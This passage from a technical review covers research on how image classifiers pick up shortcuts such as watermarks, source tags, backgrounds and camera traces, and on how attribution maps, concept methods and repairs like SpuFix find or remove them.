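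The program found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse maps. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, so this shows that clustering can recover a known shortcut.

Their aeroplane result is better evidence that explanations can uncover unknown shortcuts. The deep network had ignored the horse tag, but it had a shortcut of its own, which came from the image preparation software. The network accepts only square images, so the software had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they read maps for all 20 classes by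 eye. Clustering separated out the aeroplane maps with bright borders, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

The tag and the padding each stay in roughly the same place across images. Clustering shrunken maps probably works less well for a cue that moves around, because the maps would have little in common.

### Harmful features across ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Like Lynch and colleagues, they looked for harmful features, which can trigger a label when the object is absent. Their method examines the network's internal numbers before it makes any map.

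The last hidden layer of their network produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and the score for a class such as "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of these plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied each number by its hummingbird weight, giving 2,048 separate contributions to the score. Some contributions tend to rise and fall together across the hummingbird training photographs, for instance when a bird feeder is in view. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions in which the contributions vary most. Each direction is a *component*, and the class score splits exactly into their effects:

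hummingbird score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

Here α₁ is the amount that component 1 adds to the score for a given image, and so on.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximize that component's α. On an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used an adversarially robust network, which is trained to resist small, deliberate changes in the pixels. In each class, they took the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose generated images gave the highest confidence in the class.

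A machine-learning researcher then judged these ten components for every class. For each component, the researcher saw the generated image, the five training photographs with the highest α, and attribution maps for all six pictures. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently contained that thing, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person's check reduced them to 322, in 230 classes. They include bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

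Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They ranked the nine million pictures of another collection, OpenImages, by each component's α and inspected those at the top. They found 179 pictures that contain no freight car but that the robust network and three ordinary networks all labelled "freight car". Some of the pictures for "hummingbird" show bees on a feeder, and the networks classified these as "hummingbird" although ImageNet has a class for bees. The photographs are unedited, so the errors can't come from clumsy pasting or masking.

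The researchers turned such photographs into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. Two people confirmed that every picture showed the cue and lacked the object. The set leaves out the other 222 features, and the main evidence for those is the judgement of the two labellers. The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of their four networks had given it the wrong label, so the test set proves that the failures exist but can't be used to estimate what share of all feeder pictures a network would mislabel.

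Networks that were not used in this selection give fairer evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues scored each network by how well its confidence in a class separates real members of the class from pictures of the cue alone. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a random hummingbird photograph gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of a feeder without a hummingbird. The scores are averaged over the 100 classes, and 1 is perfect. VOLO-D5, a strong network trained only on the standard ImageNet classes, scored 0.882. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored between 0.893 and 0.921. The larger version may help because it has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, but "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

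The components also served for a repair, SpuFix, which removes their positive contribution to the class score.

### Networks trained without labels

Many developers now start with a network that has already learned from images without class labels, rather than training a classifier from scratch. They train a small classifier on the network's representation of each image, which is a list of numbers. Any shortcut the network has learned can then pass to every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) audited three such networks. CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same image.

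These networks have no class score to explain, so the researchers' method, BiLRP, explains why a network represents two images as similar. Similarity is measured as the dot product of the two representations. BiLRP uses LRP to trace each component of both representations back to the pixels, then multiplies the results to score every pair of regions, one from each image.

The similarity CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner, while in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the trucks. In photographs of fish, all three networks responded to the people holding or standing near the fish, and CLIP responded to their faces in particular. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested small classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, along with a network of the same design trained on labels.

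| Network | Trucks, original images | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original images | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck test is a clean intervention because it changes only one thing in the same photographs. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, as the maps had suggested. The researchers then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%. The fish test is weaker evidence because it compares different photographs instead of editing the same ones. Photographs with people may be harder to classify for other reasons, and the network trained with labels also lost two points.

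Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. Text in a picture helps match it with its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The researchers saw the same reliance on text in a medical version of CLIP, where shared annotations made COVID-19 radiographs look alike.

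Their audit of a defect detector found a shortcut that was spread across the image. The detector, D2Neighbors, flags a photograph of a factory product when its pixels differ too much from those of sound products. Ordinary relevance maps highlighted mostly the actual defects, but also some of the background, in no obvious pattern. The researchers then broke the relevance down by frequency, which separates coarse shapes from fine grain, and found that the background relevance came mostly from fine grain. To test this, they replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths away fine grain. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the pictures had improved. Blurring every image before detection removed almost all of this increase. Mapping relevance by frequency can therefore reveal a diffuse cue, and might also reveal compression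 traces, but researchers have to think of checking frequencies.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported such effects, in at least some cases, in every detector of unusual images it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues still present their later study as the first to show them in learning without labels.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a separate unit called a token. A transformer can run with some tokens missing, so an auditor can delete part of an image instead of painting it grey or black, which can itself mislead a network.

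Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, deleted each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared the results with the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object:

maximum index = largest fall from a token outside the box ÷ largest fall from a token inside it

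A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. The researchers computed the index for about 39,000 ImageNet photographs, leaving out those in which the box fills nearly the whole picture. They used three transformers with the same design but different training: one was trained with labels, while DINO and MAE were first trained without them. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the index averaged 0.64 for the model trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Among the photographs with high values, the researchers found some in which the most influential patch covered a watermark.

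Deleting a token is an intervention, so it confirms that the watermark raised the model's confidence on that photograph. It doesn't show that adding a watermark to another image would produce a wrong label, as pasting the horse tag onto a car did. Deleting one token at a time can also miss a shortcut that covers several, because the remaining tokens may be enough for the model to keep using it.

A high index doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut either. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring photographs and found several causes, some of which did involve context, such as the players around a ball. But in one photograph of a rapeseed field, the annotators had boxed only a few plants, so a model that used the rest of the crop scored high even though it used the correct object. Among the photographs that all three models classified correctly, the class "space bar" had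 the highest average index for the model trained with labels, 4.99, and its pictures are nearly identical to those of "typewriter keyboard". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the index against known shortcuts. They also applied the method to mammograms and show examples in which the model gave weight to tissue outside the breast, but they didn't measure the effect on diagnosis.

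### Automatic discovery through concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the search. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which predicts the results of processing steps in several layers from a small number of active features. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations of one layer. The transcoder's weights stay fixed after training, so the researchers can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another in general, not only for one image. They call this network of features a concept circuit.

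To look for shortcuts in a class, the program picks the feature that most influences the class score. It then lists the features that feed into that feature and counts how often each is active alongside it in photographs of the class from three collections. A feature counts as spurious if it is strongly connected to the top feature but rarely appears with the class. Chen and colleagues show results for two ImageNet classes, where the spurious features are graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird".

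Neuhaus and colleagues had reported both cues three years earlier. The agreement suggests that the program can recover real shortcuts, but does not yet show that it finds unknown ones. Chen and colleagues report no intervention on graffiti or feeders, and their removal experiment concerns only the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They did test whether strongly connected features matter in general, using 50 random ImageNet classes. In a transformer trained with labels, disabling the ten most strongly connected features of each class lowered accuracy from 70% to 44%, while disabling random features lowered it to 66%.

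A more serious weakness is that the rule flags features that are rare in the class. This suits a feeder that is clearly visible in 15% of hummingbird photographs. But in Waterbirds, a feature for water would be strongly connected to the waterbird class and appear in most of its photographs, so the rule would treat it as causal. Photographs from other collections help only if they break the link between water and waterbirds, which ordinary photographs of waterbirds may not do.

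### Missed shortcuts and human judgement

Audits don't measure how many shortcuts they miss, but two misses are documented. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the aeroplane padding when they read maps by eye. An earlier audit of ImageNet used looser criteria than Neuhaus and colleagues and listed 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it did not include the feeder, the graffiti or the eucalyptus. Neuhaus and colleagues showed that these cues also affect the network examined in that audit, so the audit had missed them.

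Published cases also make these methods look better than they are, since researchers have little reason to write up a search that found nothing. Several of the shortcuts were already known, including the logo on garbage trucks, which earlier work had reported for classifiers trained with labels. Finding a known shortcut is a useful check of a method, but the people reading its output knew what to look for.

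Every method still depends on people, though at different stages.

| Method | What people supply before the search | What people judge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Single LRP maps | A choice of images | Every map |
| Clustered LRP maps | A choice of class | A few groups per class |
| Components (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Class labels | Ten components for each of 1,000 classes, then a second check of those marked |
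| BiLRP (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Pairs of images, and a choice of pixels or frequencies for the defect detector | Every map, and the design of a suitable test |
| Token removal (Kang and colleagues) | A box around the object in every image | Several hundred high-scoring images |
| Concept circuits (Chen and colleagues) | Photographs of the class from several collections | The meaning of each flagged feature |

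Chen and colleagues say their discovery step needs no human annotation, but they list as a limitation that people must interpret the features. Neuhaus and colleagues needed 13 hours for 1,000 classes, a modest amount of time for ordinary objects, where anyone can tell a bird from a feeder. The same work on medical images would need a specialist.

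## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Experimenters can count an explanation method's misses and false alarms by running it on two sets of models, one trained with a planted shortcut and one without. They must first know, independently of the explanations, which models use the shortcut. Early experimenters partly assumed this without checking.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

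They explained its predictions with LIME, a method from the same paper. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides them in different combinations and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum that imitates the classifier for pictures close to the original. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation.

The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

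The test was easy, though later papers often cite its result as evidence that explanations expose shortcuts. Both mistakes involved snow, so students could work out the answer from the predictions alone, as 12 of them did. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the experiment would have given the same result if explanations simply made people distrust every classifier.

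### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a small network on these pictures, then tested it on skies and bamboo forests without animals. It labeled the skies as birds and the bamboo forests as dogs 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

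The researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gives all the weight to the background and none to the animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of the gradient method scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a looser comparison, but that comparison weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the background alone, so it partly measures the method's consistency with itself. The stricter scores still support the paper's conclusion that most of these maps can mark a background shortcut.

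The maps were less useful to people. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. After seeing predictions and maps, they rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet they didn't reject it as firmly as models that gave wrong labels. They relied mainly on the predictions, and a model that uses the background predicts well as long as the backgrounds match those in training.

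The experiment's design also had a gap, which Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a model on the same data and found it accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. The 97% therefore proves that the network could use the background but not that it ignored the animal, so a map that highlighted a dog might have been correct.

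### Shortcuts that a model has to use

Zhou and colleagues closed this gap by randomly relabelling photographs of two similar bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, with an equal chance of either label. They then altered every photograph that had received one of the two labels. Nothing in the original photographs predicts the new labels, so a network that scores far above 50% must be using the alteration.

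The alterations were a watermark, blurring, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, and pixel noise. Of 100 networks, 70 scored above 95%. Nearly all the attribution in their maps should fall inside the altered region:

share = total attribution inside the region ÷ total attribution in the whole image

Negative attributions count as positive here. The researchers measured the same region in unaltered photographs, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label.

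None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently produced maps with close to 100% of their weight in the relevant region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a map with randomly scattered weight. The maps were often better at marking a watermark than the place where one was missing, so they could mislead a user about why the network gave the negative label.

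In another trial, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each alteration was, for instance by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP gave larger watermarks a larger share, and no other combination showed a consistent trend. This is a problem for SHAP, since people most need maps for the alterations they would otherwise overlook.

They also checked whether the maps responded when the alteration was less necessary for predicting the label. They kept each photograph's original label with probability r instead of tossing a coin, so that with r = 0.8 the species alone predicts the label 80% of the time. SHAP approximates *Shapley values*, which divide credit among features by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which features could be added. Suppose a network uses the alteration to reach 100% accuracy. Adding the alteration first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Adding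 it after the species raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%. The average gain is at least 35 of the total 50 points, so the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r.

For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, which is the expected direction. The gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on photographs that had the watermark. The other alterations showed no such pattern, even with SHAP. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen maps highlight it. Because the results varied so much between alterations, a successful dry run with a watermark is little evidence that the same maps would highlight a blur.

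### Tags, stripes and blur in X-rays

Adebayo et al. (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. The three tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each faulty model, they planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They classed the blur as non-visible.

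To establish which models used the signal, they added it to clean images that the model had placed in some other class, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues had pasted the horse tag onto a car:

spurious score = images that switch to the signal's class ÷ images tested

If 360 of 400 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The comparison therefore covers only models that depend on the signal almost completely or hardly at all.

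They judged the maps by three measures of reliability, each based on SSIM. *Known spurious signal detection* compares a faulty model's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score means an engineer will see the tag highlighted. The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the faulty and normal models' maps of images without a tag. If it is high, an engineer who looks only at such images has no warning that the model is faulty. The *false alarm measure* compares the two models' maps of tagged images, and a high score means the maps look alike whether or not the model uses the tag. A variant of this measure compares the normal model's maps with the ideal map.

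The table gives the similarity to the ideal tag map for both kinds of model. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hand, faulty | Hand, normal | Knee, faulty | Knee, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
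|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly in models that ignored it as in models that relied on it. On the dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal models resembled the ideal tag map more closely than those of faulty models did. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. The impossibility theorem for attribution maps allows such failures in the worst case, and here they occurred in networks that nobody had designed to produce misleading maps.

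Guided Backpropagation had the best results on faulty models, but its maps also differed least between the two kinds of model. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones and found that this method's maps hardly changed. The maps seem to depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned, which may explain why they were so similar.

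For images without a tag, Guided Backpropagation gave faulty and normal models similar maps (0.64 to 0.75), so it would not have alerted anyone to the fault. The other three methods' maps differed more between the two kinds of model, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42, which count as weak similarity. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The conclusion is reasonable, though the measure supports it only indirectly. An engineer usually has just one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce maps this different.

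The maps failed on the blur even when the experimenters knew where to look. Their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the four methods and three tasks.

### Concepts and influential training images

The same study tested TCAV, a concept-based method. The user collects images that show a concept, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other images. It then measures how much a step in that direction raises a class's score. For bone age, the concepts were parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and a radiologist marked the examples.

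When the researchers included the tag or the stripes as concepts, TCAV distinguished faulty models from normal ones with no false alarms. It performed poorly on the blur, even when they included that as a concept. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the models. The models may still have differed, but an engineer who hadn't thought to test for a tag would have had no clear evidence of a fault. The researchers also examined ACE, a variant that uses image segments as candidate concepts so that nobody has to name them. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

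A third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For all three signals, including the blur, when a test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model was faulty. The user still has to pick a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check, which counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, can be misleading. This count was higher for the faulty models, presumably because the planted signal gave the images of its class something extra in common.

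### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers told a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They rated how willing they were to recommend the model on the same scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

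| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who both knew about the possible signals and had TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. One likely reason is that each TCAV score is labelled with a name, whereas people viewing a map have to decide for themselves what a bright patch means.

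The explanations helped uninformed participants somewhat. With each type, their median rating of the faulty model was 3, one point lower than in the control group, and these differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Medians on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure. In the control group, informed participants rated the faulty model above the sound one, which their knowledge of the tag can't explain.

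In the husky study, by contrast, nearly everyone spotted the snow. Those students had all studied machine learning, and they saw two mistakes that pointed to the cue. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompts people to look for a cue, unlike a question about recommending a product. Neither study tested radiologists on X-rays, so neither shows how well a specialist would spot an unfamiliar tag.

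### Information that a classifier can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations may help with unknown shortcuts. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty model. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and any higher score means that the explanations carry some information about the shortcut.

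For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The researchers trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30. They ran the experiment on two image collections, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid shapes in a scene), with three types of explanation: Integrated Gradients maps, influential training images, and a concept method.

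The table gives the scores for the hardest images, which contain no planted signal and belong to classes unrelated to it.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 59% | 69% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Influential images | 86% | 83% | 71% | 62% | 84% | 65% |
| Concepts | 58% | 60% | 65% | 56% | 64% | 57% |

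All the scores are above chance. The maps from 3dshapes identified faulty models almost perfectly, even though the images were unrelated to the shortcut and Cardozo and colleagues thought a person could not see any sign of it in the maps. Maps were the best explanation on 3dshapes, but influential images were the best on dSprites, so the experiment gives no general ranking of the methods.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They tested these measures on artificial maps that were either ideal or pure noise. On the measure for detecting a known signal, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97, and the other two measures separated them no better. On Cardozo and colleagues' own measure, the ideal maps scored 82% and the noise 51%. Adebayo and colleagues had reported an SSIM of almost zero between random images, so the index evidently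 depends heavily on the kind of image and noise. The absolute values in the X-ray study are therefore hard to interpret. Comparing faulty and normal models is safer because it uses the same index on the same images.

The high divergence scores don't show that an engineer could do what the classifier did, because it was trained on labelled explanations from 140 models, all concerning the same signal it was then tested on. The hardest test images lacked the shortcut, but the shortcut was still known in advance. An engineer who can train 70 models with a planted stripe must already suspect that stripes are a shortcut, and could more simply add a stripe to some images and count how many predictions change.

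The second classifier may also have detected something other than the shortcut. Training on altered images could leave small differences throughout a network, and any of these would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of model. A better experiment would train the classifier on models with one signal, such as a tag, and test it on models with another, such as a blur. If it still recognised the faulty models, developers could train it once and use it to detect shortcuts that nobody had thought of. It might then be useful even at a modest accuracy, because a developer can run thousands of images through one model and combine the results, provided that the errors aren't all in the same direction.

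Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as often imperceptible to people, but they ran no trial with human users. The 200-person study is better evidence on that point. Its uninformed participants did not find enough in the explanations to reject a faulty model. The two papers are compatible for now, because the explanations contain traces of the shortcut that people can't recognize without help.

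### Camera traces in real encoders

Researchers planted the signals in all these experiments, and the methods did worst on blur and noise. That failure matters much in practice only if real photographs contain such signals. Stojnić and colleagues, whose work on JPEG compression showed that invisible traces can become shortcuts, looked for naturally occurring shortcuts in *vision encoders*, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

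Their largest source was a collection of about 40 million captioned web images that still had the settings recorded by the camera. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings varied with the topic. Photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They measured the strength of the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other. V was 0.255 between topic and a combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The link between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet was much weaker, at 0.047.

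They then trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million of these images, with the link unchanged, strengthened to 0.396 or weakened to 0.166. To test reliance on the camera, they gave each encoder a photograph from, say, a smartphone and had it find a photograph of the same subject from a digital camera. The wrong candidates all came from the same type of camera as the original in one condition, and from the other type in the second. An encoder that doesn't rely on the camera type should do equally well in both. The gap between the two conditions was larger after training with the stronger link and tended to be smaller after training with the weaker one. The encoders trained on the stronger link were also the worst at ordinary recognition. This second finding is less certain, because the researchers changed the link by choosing which topics to include, which could affect recognition in other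 ways.

Invisible signals also have a modest effect on ordinary models, without any manipulation. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the gap between the two camera conditions was 3.5 percentage points. A simple classifier using the same network's internal representation identified the camera's maker 24% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine makers. The 3.5-point gap comes from a test in which all the wrong candidates are chosen to mislead the encoder, so the loss in everyday use is probably smaller. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much these traces distort practical applications and the benchmarks that developers use to compare encoders.

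An attempt to remove the traces provides some evidence that they do harm. The researchers added one layer to a finished encoder and trained it to hide the JPEG setting while keeping the rest of the representation close to the original. On the ResNet-50, this reduced the camera gap from 3.5 to 2.3 points, although the training had used no camera data, and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point. On other, widely used encoders, the layer often improved recognition of drawings, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs. The encoders most sensitive to the traces improved the most, while some of the less sensitive ones got worse.

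These natural links are much weaker than the planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues' maps failed to mark a blur that could change more than 85% of a model's predictions, so similar maps are unlikely to reveal a camera trace that affects a few percent of predictions. Stojnić and colleagues could detect the traces because they had a record of which camera took each photograph. A developer can run the same tests for any recorded property, but must first decide that the property is worth checking.

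## Experiments in repairing models with explanations

An engineer who finds that her classifier relies on a hospital tag still has to remove that reliance. She can change the training loss, edit the trained model, or make new training images in which the tag no longer predicts the diagnosis. In each case, she uses the explanation to decide which pixels, internal features or objects to change.

### Penalising gradients in marked regions

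Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the training loss that discourages a network from responding to pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. For each training image n, the person supplies a mask A, which is 1 for every pixel d that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

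Here x_nd is the value of pixel d, p_nk is the probability the network gives class k, and θ is the set of network weights. The derivative is the gradient, so the middle term grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the output. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. The researchers chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions rather than enlarge them in relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a useful gradient should be.

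They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square encoded the digit, and in the test images it was random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When they masked the squares during training, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

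Only some images need masks. On a simpler set of tiny coloured images, where two rules both gave the right label, masks on about 1,000 images (5% of the set) made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included the masked images.

Choosing the penalty's strength, λ₁, is harder because validation accuracy is unreliable when the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size. If λ₁ is much larger, the penalty outweighs the prediction error and the network guesses at random.

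A small gradient guarantees only that small changes to a pixel have little effect. The squares in Decoy MNIST's training images have ten shades, one for each digit, so a network's output could be flat around each shade and change sharply between them. Its gradients in the square would then be zero on every training image, even though it relied on the square completely. The test accuracy suggests that this didn't happen. But a hospital tag is either present or absent, and penalizing a model's sensitivity to small changes in the tag's brightness may not prevent it from using the tag's presence.

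### Masks learned from image labels

Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to produce their own masks using only the ordinary image labels. A convolutional network represents an image at several depths as a grid of cells, each holding a list of features. AIM adds a small module that assigns each cell a 1 or a 0 and erases the cells with a 0 before the classifier uses them. The module learns from the same classification error as the rest of the network, with no penalty on gradients.

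For datasets with strong shortcuts, the researchers also limited how much of the grid the module could keep, with the extra loss

(r − τ)²

where r is the share of cells kept and τ is a target that falls during training from 100% to 35% or 25%. The network therefore has to learn to label the image from a small part of it.

On standard Waterbirds, four variants of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to between 90.7% and 92.7%. On a harder version, where every training bird stands on the matching background, they raised it from 39.6% to between 73.6% and 78.1%. The network was a ConvNeXt, a newer design than the ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, so some of the progress on this benchmark comes from better starting networks.

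These results are consistent with Lin and colleagues' proof that images and labels alone can't identify the shortcut. In the harder version, bird and background fit the training labels equally well, so something else must favor the bird. One likely source is the limit on area, because a bird often fits into a quarter of the picture and a lake usually doesn't. Another is the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many birds. In an X-ray, a limit on area could favor the shortcut, because a hospital tag takes up much less space than a diffuse sign of disease.

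### Subtracting a spurious component

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can edit it. Neuhaus and colleagues had split each ImageNet class score into components and marked the spurious ones by hand. Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts what those components add:

repaired score = original score − sum, over the spurious components, of max(α, 0)

Suppose the bird-feeder component contributes 3 of the 9 points in a hummingbird score. SpuFix subtracts those 3 points, so the repaired score is 6. If the component's contribution is negative, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged, because a negative value does not indicate a feeder.

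The components come from one adversarially robust network, but SpuFix can transfer them to others. For each spurious component, it finds the direction in the other network's last layer whose values vary most closely with α across the class's training photographs. It then removes the positive contribution along that direction. The transfer requires no new labels or training.

The table shows the effect on Spurious ImageNet, the researchers' photographs of cues without the object, where a separation score of 1 is perfect.

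| Network | Separation before | Separation after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
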